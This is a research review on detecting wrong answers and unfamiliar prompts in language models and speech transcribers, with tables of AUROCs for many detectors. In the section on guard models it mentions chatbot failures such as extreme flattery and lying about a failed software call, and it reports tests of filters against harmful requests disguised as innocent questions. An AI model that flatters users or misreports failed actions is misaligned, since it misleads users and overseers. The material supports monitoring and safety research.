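A large vocabulary may still harm other detectors. Huang and Li changed the number of classes the classifier had to distinguish, whereas in this test the model always chose among all 128,256 tokens and only the detector ignored some of them. The boundary score also avoids two known difficulties with large label sets, because it doesn't depend on how the softmax divides probability among similar tokens and doesn't need a Gaussian for each token. The results are therefore weak evidence about the MSP or a per-token Mahalanobis distance. Because the task was to find wrong answers, the effect of k on detecting unfamiliar inputs remains unknown.

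### Tokens chosen at random

The third obstacle is that both scores are defined for the top token, which may not be the token the model wrote. An image classifier always returns its top class, but a language model often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and it departs from the top choice more often at higher temperatures.

Temperature made little difference. At four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, average AUROCs on CSQA were 0.68 to 0.69 for the boundary score, 0.66 to 0.68 for the closeness score and 0.62 to 0.63 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores "catch up" after an unlikely token, because the model soon becomes uncertain and this is reflected in the scores on the following tokens.

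Another possibility is that the model usually wrote the top token anyway. Liu and colleagues also computed the closeness score for the token actually written, and the results differed from the originals by at most 0.0023. The difference would also be small if the two tokens were nearly always the same, so the experiment cannot confirm the catching-up explanation.

### Results on reasoning questions

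The main comparison adds a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and two sets of mathematics questions. GSM8K contains school word problems with numerical answers, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems. The models generated the answers being judged by always choosing the most probable token.

Three of the older methods compare several answers to the same question. Lexical similarity measures how many word sequences the answers share. SelfCheckGPT checks for contradictions between the answers. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Each method used three answers here. The table gives AUROCs.

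| Method | Llama: CSQA | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: AQuA | Qwen: CSQA | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Maximum probability | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.629 | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.606 | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
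| Closeness | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Boundary, all tokens | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| Boundary, chosen k | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The boundary score beat perplexity in every column, by 0.03 to 0.10 when it used all tokens. Choosing k on training questions added at most 0.011, and the best choice for Qwen on GSM8K was the whole vocabulary. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so differences of 0.03 there could easily be due to chance.

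These improvements are useful, but the scores are still not high. On CSQA with Llama, the detector ranks about three in ten pairs of a wrong and a correct answer in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues report no error rates at a fixed threshold, so an operator cannot tell how many correct answers the detector would block.

The low figures for maximum probability on Qwen look like an artifact. A score that is the same for every answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.500, and that figure recurs with four other Qwen models. The score would be constant if the method took the highest probability anywhere in an answer, since nearly every long answer contains a token whose probability rounds to 1. The table is therefore poor evidence about the averaged MSP.

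The boundary score continued to perform well on larger models. With Qwen-3-32B, it reached 0.806 on GSM8K, compared with 0.769 for perplexity and 0.758 for closeness. It also scored highest on CSQA, with 0.657 compared with 0.584 for perplexity. On TruthfulQA, which asks open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, closeness reached 0.682, the boundary score 0.678 and perplexity 0.638. Another language model judged which of the TruthfulQA answers were true, and its mistakes would affect all three figures.

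Computing the scores adds very little time. Llama took 31.94 milliseconds per token without a detector, 32.54 with the closeness score and 32.71 with the boundary score at k = 1,000, an increase of about 2% each. Perplexity requires less arithmetic but took 32.88 milliseconds, so differences this small probably depend on the implementation.

### Sampling several answers

The methods that generated three answers usually performed worse than the new scores, despite needing far more computation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid reasoning, since two correct solutions can reach the same conclusion through different text. More samples did not help SelfCheckGPT, whose AUROC on AQuA with Llama was 0.660 with three answers, 0.655 with five and 0.665 with ten.

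A detector can instead ignore the reasoning and compare only the final answers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team, does this with answer entropy, which is calculated from how often each final answer occurs. If eight of ten answers are 18 and two are 20, the entropy is −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) = 0.50. If five different answers occur twice each, it is 1.61.

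With ten answers from the same Llama model, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.707 on CSQA and 0.765 on GSM8K. The boundary score's best results were 0.692 and 0.764. These figures are only roughly comparable, because answer entropy predicts whether the most common of the ten answers is wrong, while the boundary score applies to a single answer. Still, the 2026 comparison left out answer entropy, which may be the strongest sampling method for questions with a definite final answer.

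The 2025 paper improves answer entropy further by adding small random amounts to the model's internal values, so that each answer comes from a slightly different model. This noise injection raised the AUROC to 0.728 on CSQA and 0.827 on GSM8K. It resembles the boundary score, since an answer that changes under a small disturbance is probably near a boundary. The boundary score estimates this closeness from one answer, whereas noise injection tests it by generating ten. An operator who can generate ten answers per question would probably do better with noise injection on mathematics.

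Liu and colleagues report that their scores are weaker on short factual answers. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, both correct and incorrect answers are often only a few tokens long, and the advantage over older methods can disappear. They do not settle the cause, but one likely reason is that a three-token answer provides only three measurements to average, while a written solution provides dozens. Answer entropy does not depend on length in this way, and it reached 0.774 on TriviaQA with the same Llama model even without noise.

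### Maximum probability and energy on other models

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the MSP and the energy score as wrong-answer detectors. Energy had the higher AUROC in 10 of 16 combinations of model and question set: seven of eight on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reading, but only three of eight on mathematics and scientific theorems. On reading questions with Llama-3.1-8B, energy had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for the MSP. On theorem questions with a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, energy had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the MSP.

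The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.47 with Llama2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 0.88 with a DeepSeek-trained version of Llama-8B, which has about 128,000. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that a larger vocabulary helps, but it is another case of a classifier score working with a large one.

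Ding and colleagues' own score measures how widely an answer's token vectors are spread within each layer and how far the most important ones move between layers. Both tend to be smaller for wrong answers, and the score usually detected them better than the MSP and energy did. However, Saghir found that a version adapted to input texts depended heavily on their length. Its AUROC for separating spam from ordinary messages fell from 0.92 to 0.53 when Saghir compared only texts of similar length. Liu and colleagues do not report checking for an effect of length. Their scores are averages over tokens, which limits the direct effect, but wrong solutions may still differ from correct ones in length and style.

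Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) combine the energy score with sampling in *Semantic Energy*. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers mean the same thing, so it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. Their method also groups answers by meaning, but it scores them with an energy computed from the logits, which can still differ between a repeated mistake and a repeated correct answer. They report significant improvements over semantic entropy on several benchmarks.

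### When the questions change

Liu and colleagues computed each AUROC in their comparison on a single set of questions, but a chatbot receives many kinds of question and needs one threshold that works for all of them. Suppose correct answers score 6 in mathematics and 3 in history, while wrong answers score 4 in mathematics and 1 in history. The AUROC is 1 within each subject but only 0.75 in an equal mixture, because wrong mathematics answers score higher than correct history answers.

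Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found that many scores based on a model's internal vectors have this problem. The scores shifted substantially with the kind of task, and a simple normalization to correct for this raised the AUROC by 0.34 in tests that mixed several kinds of task. They also made artificial answers that were wrong in different ways, such as being irrelevant or incoherent, and found that different scores detected different faults.

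Detectors that learn from labeled answers can fail more completely. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that much of the leading methods' success on RAGTruth, a popular dataset, came from a misleading pattern in the data. On data from other sources, all the methods they analyzed performed close to guessing. The closeness and boundary scores have no trained parameters that could pick up such a pattern, and they worked on several datasets. But an operator still has to choose a threshold using some set of questions, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether a threshold chosen on one kind of question works on another.

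## Large language models whose training data cannot be sampled: three substitutes

Ren and colleagues trained their summarizer on BBC articles, so they could draw the reference set for their Mahalanobis distance from those articles. An operator who uses a general language model usually has no comparable data, because the developer keeps the training data secret. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues computed a point from the output layer that can replace only the average of the data, and a Mahalanobis distance also needs the spread.

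Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing training data: good answers to a particular task, the model before fine-tuning, and a collection of acceptable prompts. Each gives "in-distribution" a different meaning.

### Which training data should count

Yang and colleagues describe how developers first pretrain a language model on a massive and varied collection of text, then adapt it through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose the pretraining data includes Swahili recipes and the fine-tuning data contains only English conversations. A new Swahili recipe resembles the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data, so whether it is OOD depends on which stage's data one compares it with.

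Access to all the pretraining data would not be enough to tell when a language model's answers can be trusted. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, point out that a model's performance on that data would be uneven and could be low for some tasks. If a summarizer was trained to summarize BBC articles, a new text's similarity to those articles is a reason to expect a decent summary. Similarity is a much weaker reason to trust a language model's answer, because most of the model's training texts were used only for next-token prediction.

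The same uncertainty makes detectors hard to test. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies guard models, which read a chatbot's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Existing guard models were trained on so many safety examples that researchers have difficulty finding a failure that is new to them, and developers would probably train the next models on any failure the researchers found.

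Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 labeled conversations. They left out several known kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about a failed software call, and used these as OOD tests. The underlying model's pretraining data may have included such behavior, but they argue that guard models learn what is safe mostly from later training. This method works for researchers who can train a model themselves, but an operator with a finished model still needs a reference set.

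### Good answers to a particular task

Vazhentsev and colleagues build the reference set from the model's own answers. They give the model prompts from one task, score each answer, and keep the hidden vectors of all the tokens in the good answers. On tasks with a definite answer, such as school mathematics, they keep only fully correct answers. On other tasks, they keep answers that score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of quality.

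They fit a single Gaussian to these token vectors at each layer. For a new answer, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of every token and average the distances. Ren and colleagues, and Vazhentsev's own 2023 study, had instead averaged the vectors first and then measured one distance.

The order matters in Hofmann and colleagues' toy case, where averaging made normal and abnormal texts look the same. Suppose the normal tokens scatter around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. Their variance is 2.01 along the diagonal joining the two points and 0.01 across it. A normal token at (1, 1) then has a squared distance of 2/2.01 ≈ 1, and an abnormal one at (−1, 1) has 2/0.01 = 200.

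Vazhentsev and colleagues tested how well the method detects wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. They used the same measure as the LM-Polygraph benchmark, where 0 is no better than withholding answers at random and 1 is perfect.

Distances between averaged vectors mostly scored near or below zero. They were useful only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and even there they did not beat the probability of the whole answer. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except SAMSum, where all the distances performed about equally. The middle layers usually worked best. Fitting the Gaussian without the bad answers also helped, by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA.

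The best layer varies from task to task, so the researchers also trained a predictor that uses all the layers. They split the prompts into two parts, fitted the Gaussians on one, and computed the average distance at every layer for each answer in the other. Distances at different layers are strongly correlated, so the researchers compressed them into ten numbers and used a linear regression on those to predict the answer's quality. The version in the table uses relative distances, which are calculated by subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian.

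One variant adds the probability of the whole answer to the regression. Another, the hybrid, computes the two scores separately and then combines them, with settings tuned on sample data. To test the predictors on an unfamiliar task, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained them on 400 examples from each dataset except one, then tested them on that one. The table shows results for Llama.

| Score | SAMSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
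|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.218 | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Distances, same task | 0.282 | 0.559 | 0.251 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| Distances and probability, same task | 0.408 | 0.575 | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.816 |
| Distances and probability, new task | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.598 | 0.681 |
| Hybrid, same task | 0.297 | 0.506 | 0.308 | 0.653 | 0.609 |
| Hybrid, new task | 0.229 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.644 | 0.770 |

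With training examples from the same task, the regression on distances and probability did better than probability alone on four of these five datasets. On new tasks, it did worse than probability alone on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA. The hybrid did better on new tasks, and Vazhentsev and colleagues stress that it had the best average rank there. But its scores on SAMSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA are within 0.011 of plain probability's, so the distances added almost nothing on those datasets. Its advantage comes from SciQ (science questions) and MMLU.

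The MMLU result is still striking because that test is multiple choice, while the training examples were summaries and free-form answers. It is also hard to explain, since the hybrid did better without training examples from MMLU (0.770) than with them (0.609).

SAPLMA, an older detector that trains a small neural network on the hidden vectors, performed much worse. Its score on MedQUAD fell from 0.490 to 0.129, and on MMLU it was slightly worse than random. Distances from good answers seem to transfer to new tasks better than raw hidden vectors do, though Vazhentsev and colleagues advise caution on tasks not used for training.

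The method also performs poorly on some familiar tasks. On CNN/DailyMail summaries judged by AlignScore, the regression with probability scored 0.016, compared with 0.242 for perplexity. On TriviaQA quiz questions, distances without probability scored 0.394, far below the 0.687 scored by the answer's probability.

An operator with one well-defined task needs only modest amounts of scored data and extra computation. On most datasets, 200 to 500 scored answers worked nearly as well as several thousand. The calculation added 5% to 8% to the running time, whereas methods that sample several answers added at least 315%.

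### The model before fine-tuning

Many operators use a general model that someone has fine-tuned for a particular field. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treat the fine-tuning data as in-distribution and use the original model, called the base model, to represent everything else. Their OOD score compares the probability that the two models give a text:

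S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

A high value means fine-tuning made the text less likely. The method needs no reference set, because the difference between the models already reflects the fine-tuning data.

The justification is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. If OOD texts come from a distribution p_out and familiar texts from p_in, no detector with the same false-alarm rate catches more OOD texts than one that sets a threshold on p_out(x)/p_in(x). Nobody knows either distribution, so Zhang and colleagues approximate p_in with the fine-tuned model and p_out with the base model, reasoning that an OOD input will usually still be ordinary human language. A detector that uses only a text's raw probability in effect assumes that p_out is uniform, which makes a string of random characters as likely as a sentence.

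The ratio removes whatever makes a text likely in general. Let g(x) be the factor by which fine-tuning changed the probability of a text, so that p_tuned(x) = p_base(x) × g(x). Then

S(x) = p_base(x) / [p_base(x) × g(x)] = 1 / g(x)

Common words and good grammar raise p_base(x), which cancels. Only the effect of fine-tuning remains. The same thing happens token by token, since the logarithm of S is a sum of differences:

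log S(x) = [log p_base(x₁) − log p_tuned(x₁)] + … + [log p_base(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1}) − log p_tuned(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})]

If both models are equally sure that "of" follows "because", that token contributes zero.

Suppose a model has been fine-tuned on legal documents and receives two texts.

| Text | Tokens | Base probability per token | Tuned probability per token | Tuned probability of the text | log S |
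|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sentence | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −13.9 |
| Chat message | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 |

Both models give the chat message a much higher probability than the legal sentence because it is shorter. A detector based on raw probability would therefore flag the legal sentence as the unusual one, while the ratio ranks the two correctly.

Length still has some effect on the score. Each token adds evidence, so a two-token legal phrase with the same probabilities would have a log S of only −1.4. Short texts therefore end up close to the boundary.

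The table gives AUROCs for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For each row, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only the familiar texts.

| Familiar texts | OOD texts | Raw probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from movie reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Requests with other intents | 0.912 | 0.993 |
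| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests with other intents | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that raw probability ranked nearly every pair backward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences from reviews. The length difference also makes the perfect score in the first row less impressive, because counting words would probably separate those texts almost as well. The IMDB row is better evidence, because the ratio still separated the texts completely. Raw probability no longer ranked them backward, so length cannot have been the whole difference.

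Labels are still useful when they are available. A Mahalanobis detector that used them reached 0.982 on CLINC150, which has 150 intents. On SNIPS, where the familiar requests had only five intents, it reached 0.978, and the ratio did slightly better.

The ratio detected spam text messages less well than raw probability did. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so spam does not look like ordinary language. Both models therefore assign it a low probability, and the ratio cancels out this signal. Using a larger model made detection worse, with an AUROC of 0.810. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on examples of spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but an operator with such examples could train a spam filter instead.

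The ratio worked less well on short questions. MetaMath is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. With competition problems as in-distribution and encyclopedia questions as OOD, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21. Zhang and colleagues then let the model answer and applied the ratio to its answer, since a strange answer can reveal an unsuitable question. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath noted that 30 states have them, calculated that this was 60% of the states, and gave 30 as its final answer.

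This helped, but the best formula depended on the model. On the encyclopedia questions with MetaMath, the ratio for the answer alone reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the ratio for the answer given the question reached 0.74. With a model fine-tuned on law, the figures were 0.91 and 0.39, and the second formula fell to 0.005 on a set of practical everyday questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the answer alone and report that its AUROC always exceeded 0.5, but their appendix lists 0.496 for a larger MetaMath model. With MetaMath, the ratio for the answer given the question also did better in all three main tests.

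All these models had been fine-tuned on fairly narrow material. Developers of a general chatbot fine-tune it on a broad mixture, which leaves less for the ratio to detect. The method also requires token probabilities from both versions of the model. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object to the extra computation needed to run two models and to the assumption that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. They propose a detector that doesn't use the language model.

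### A collection of acceptable prompts

Ganguly and colleagues let the operator decide what is in-distribution by collecting examples of acceptable use. Their detector, T3, which they present as a safety filter, flags any prompt that looks unlike those examples. Because T3 learns only from safe prompts, its makers do not have to predict what harmful ones will look like.

T3 turns each prompt into a vector with three text encoders, which are models separate from the chatbot and trained to give similar texts similar vectors. It therefore works even when an API hides the chatbot's own vectors. T3 rescales every vector to length 1, so that distance depends only on direction. Earlier work gave some reason to expect this to suit language models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) asked whether findings from small models carry over to large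 ones, and found that a simple detector based on the angle between vectors did best.

For each encoder, T3 computes four numbers from the nearest neighbors of a prompt. Two of them depend on balls drawn around the reference prompts, each just large enough to reach the k-th nearest reference prompt:

- **Precision** is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one ball and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.

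The other two use a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor among the other prompts being tested:

- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts inside this ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if the ball contains any reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

The three encoders together give 12 numbers per prompt. Ganguly and colleagues model the typical values of these numbers for safe prompts with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a set of points.

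Suppose k is 1, each vector has a single coordinate, and the reference prompts lie at 0, 1 and 3. Their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 0.5 falls inside two of the three balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. A new prompt at 8 falls inside none, so its precision and density are both 0.

Recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts. If the only other new prompt is the one at 0.5, the ball around 8 has a radius of 7.5 and contains the reference prompts at 1 and 3. Coverage is 1, as for a normal prompt. If a third new prompt arrives at 8.5, the radius shrinks to 0.5 and coverage falls to 0. These two measurements therefore work best when unusual prompts arrive together and resemble one another, which is more typical of a benchmark than of a single attacker among ordinary users.

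### What the error rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the harmful ones, but their published numbers do not fit this definition. On a test set with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, they report rates of 22.17% and 25.17% for the two versions of T3. These equal 133 and 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives either figure. On a smaller test set with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46.

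The figures thus appear to follow the convention of Hofmann and colleagues, in which the detector is set to pass 95% of safe prompts and FPR95 is the share of harmful prompts it misses. If so, the false-alarm rate on ordinary safe prompts was fixed at 5% for every detector, and the paper's claim to reduce false positives by up to 40 times refers to missed harmful prompts.

The next table gives the AUROC and the share of harmful texts missed for T3 with the support vector machine, the guard model PolyGuard, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity.

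| Test set | T3 | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 / 2.0% | 0.783 / 53.2% | 0.921 / 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 / 3.5% | 0.879 / 22.2% | 0.979 / 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 / 17.2% | 0.790 / 54.5% | 0.971 / 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 / 17.3% | 0.867 / 66.5% | 0.790 / 95.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 / 58.5% | 0.860 / 64.5% | 0.725 / 95.0% |
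| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608 / 87.6% | 0.807 / 72.7% | 0.792 / 84.3% |
| XSTest (borderline requests) | 0.580 / 87.6% | 0.801 / 87.1% | 0.793 / 73.8% |

T3 was excellent on hate speech and offensive posts, but Perspective API was slightly better on Civil Comments. On BeaverTails and XSTest, T3 did only a little better than guessing.

Much of T3's success comes from the measurements that depend on other new prompts. In a separate test on four collections, T3 missed 21% to 35% of the harmful texts when it used only precision and density, and at most 1.6% when it used all four measurements. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance between text vectors, which scores each prompt separately, had an AUROC of only 0.27 on AdvBench. By that measure, harmful requests were closer to the center of the safe prompts than most safe prompts were. T3 may have caught them partly because requests in one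 benchmark are so similar, although Ganguly and colleagues did not test this.

They also report that T3 transfers well without retraining. On harmful prompts from five fields, its AUROC ranged from 0.962 for social media to 0.998 for human resources. On toxic prompts in 14 languages, its AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while that of the guard model DuoGuard varied far more, from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French. DuoGuard did better than T3 in some languages, including English.

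T3 also added little running time when it checked the text every 20 words during generation, 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

A prompt can be unusual without being harmful, or harmful without being unusual, which is the obvious objection to this kind of filter. Most of these tests cannot be used to assess that objection, because the safe and harmful texts come from different sources. The safe examples are mainly instructions and questions written for AI assistants, while many of the harmful ones are social media posts. A detector could separate them by recognizing social media posts, and would then also flag friendly posts. The transfer tests have the same weakness. Ganguly and colleagues did not report how often T3 flags harmless questions about human resources or harmless prompts in Japanese.

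T3 failed when both kinds of text came from HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the one they preferred. With the preferred replies as in-distribution and the rejected ones as OOD, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, since the preferred replies also contain a lot of profanity and the two replies in a pair are often nearly identical. They say T3 works when the reference set represents safe use. However, the appendix lists HH-RLHF as the source of a quarter of the reference prompts in the main experiments, while the main text names only the other three sources and describes the set as free of toxic examples.

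Their second reply concerns attacks disguised as innocent requests. They tested T3 on 46 harmful prompts reworded as a student's questions, and it separated them from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.98. But all 46 were reworded by the same method, so T3 may have detected that method's style. The test included no harmless questions in the same style, so it doesn't show whether T3 would flag those too.

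The most favorable evidence comes from OR-Bench, which combines harmful prompts that a chatbot should refuse with safe prompts that sound dangerous. Both kinds come from the same benchmark, so a difference in source is less of a worry. T3 had an AUROC of 0.934 and missed 25.2% of the harmful prompts. DuoGuard had almost the same AUROC, 0.931, but missed 43.5%. The guard model Llama Guard missed only 14.8%.

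For this test, though, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. The result shows that a detector can learn to accept alarming but harmless requests when it has thousands of examples, but not how many such requests a detector fitted to everyday requests would block.

The objection matters less when an operator wants to limit a chatbot to one subject. A mathematics tutoring chatbot can reasonably decline a request for a recipe, even though the request is harmless. With mathematics as the reference set and cooking or philosophy as OOD, nearly every detector tested was close to perfect.

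Ganguly and colleagues concede that typicality is not enough for general safety filtering. They note that guard models also fail on unfamiliar data, and suggest using T3 to screen for unusual prompts and a reasoning model to assess borderline ones. Feng and colleagues tested a related combination, which flags a conversation if a guard model classifies it as unsafe or an OOD detector classifies it as unfamiliar. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to a guard model raised the share of unfamiliar failures it caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

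Feng and colleagues accept that such a system will also flag harmless anomalies. They suggest that developers add these to the training data so they are no longer OOD, and argue that some false alarms may be worth the chance of catching a catastrophic failure. To measure false alarms, they include in their benchmark 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which is unfamiliar to the detector.

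## Deployed systems: a speech transcriber that invents text, and what an operator can measure

OpenAI released the speech recognizer Whisper in 2022 with three simple checks, one of which is a form of perplexity. Whisper still produces fluent sentences for recordings in which nobody speaks, and the checks miss most of these sentences.

Whisper is a text generator conditioned on audio. An encoder processes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time, and a decoder writes the transcript token by token. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, as they describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022).

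### Invented text in recorded interviews

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper adds text that nobody said. They used interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent every segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice in April and May 2023.

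They expected invented text to change from one run to the next, so they selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more than the speaker had said, then reviewed these by hand. In one segment, the speaker says only to pick the bread and peanut butter. The first transcript continues with softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second with sticks dipped in egg wash.

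The review confirmed invented text in at least one of the two runs for 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 of about 26,280 transcripts contained invented text, or about 1.2%. Both percentages are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that is identical in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, false names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as invented web links or messages thanking viewers, in 8%. In one case, a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella became an account of a killer with a "terror knife".

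The transcriber invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. The gap remained, at 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers matched speakers by age, education and other characteristics. They suspect that pauses contribute to the gap, because 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Their regression supports a modest effect, with the odds of invented text rising by about 28% when the silent share rises from 15% to 41% and nothing else changes.

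Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and it still invented text on only 12 of them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented none on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not reveal segments on which only the other services fail.

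### Use in hospitals

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that the text Whisper invents could include imagined medical treatments (*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). Schellmann also co-wrote the AphasiaBank study. According to IT Brew (2024), the investigation found that some 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems in the United States used a Whisper-based note-taking tool from Nabla. OpenAI's guidelines advised caution in "high-risk domains".

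The AphasiaBank rate does not apply directly to consultations, which have different speakers and recording conditions. But even a small rate adds up over a conversation. If each sentence had an independent 1.2% risk of containing invented text, a conversation of 100 sentences would have a 70% chance of containing at least one invention.

### The checks in Whisper's code

Whisper's code computes three numbers for each segment. A copy of the documentation on Mintlify lists their default thresholds, which match the values in the original paper.

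- **Mean log-probability** is the average log-probability of the tokens written. The threshold is −1, which corresponds to a perplexity of e, or about 2.72.
- **Compression ratio** is the size of the text divided by its size after compression. The threshold is 2.4. Repeated phrases compress well, so a transcript stuck in a loop gets a high ratio.
- **No-speech probability** is the probability of a special token that marks audio without speech. The threshold is 0.6.

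The first two checks can trigger a retry. Whisper starts at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. If the mean log-probability is too low or the compression ratio too high, it tries again at 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0. If every attempt fails, the code normally keeps the last one.

Radford and colleagues found the no-speech probability insufficient by itself, so the code discards a segment as silent only if it also fails the first check, with a mean log-probability below −1. SemanticDiff's *Bugfix* records a later correction that stopped the code from treating a segment as silent when only the compression check had failed.

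The table applies these rules to five invented cases.

| Mean log-probability | Compression ratio | No-speech probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Keep the text |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Keep the text |
| −0.3 | 4.0 | 0.1 | Retry |
| −1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Retry |
| −1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Discard as silence |

The second row is the weak point, because a confident transcript overrides even a strong sign of silence. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, gave Whisper large-v3 26,963 recordings meant to contain no speech. With the default thresholds, 86.9% passed as speech. The invented text often had a high mean log-probability, and the no-speech probability was often low, so both signals failed together. Some recordings did contain voices or music, but removing these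 from one collection lowered its pass rate only from 75.0% to 73.6%.

Published rates vary widely because researchers count different things. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) counted only outputs with letters or numbers and found them for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output, even a lone full stop, and found it for 99.97% of the recordings in a collection of city sounds.

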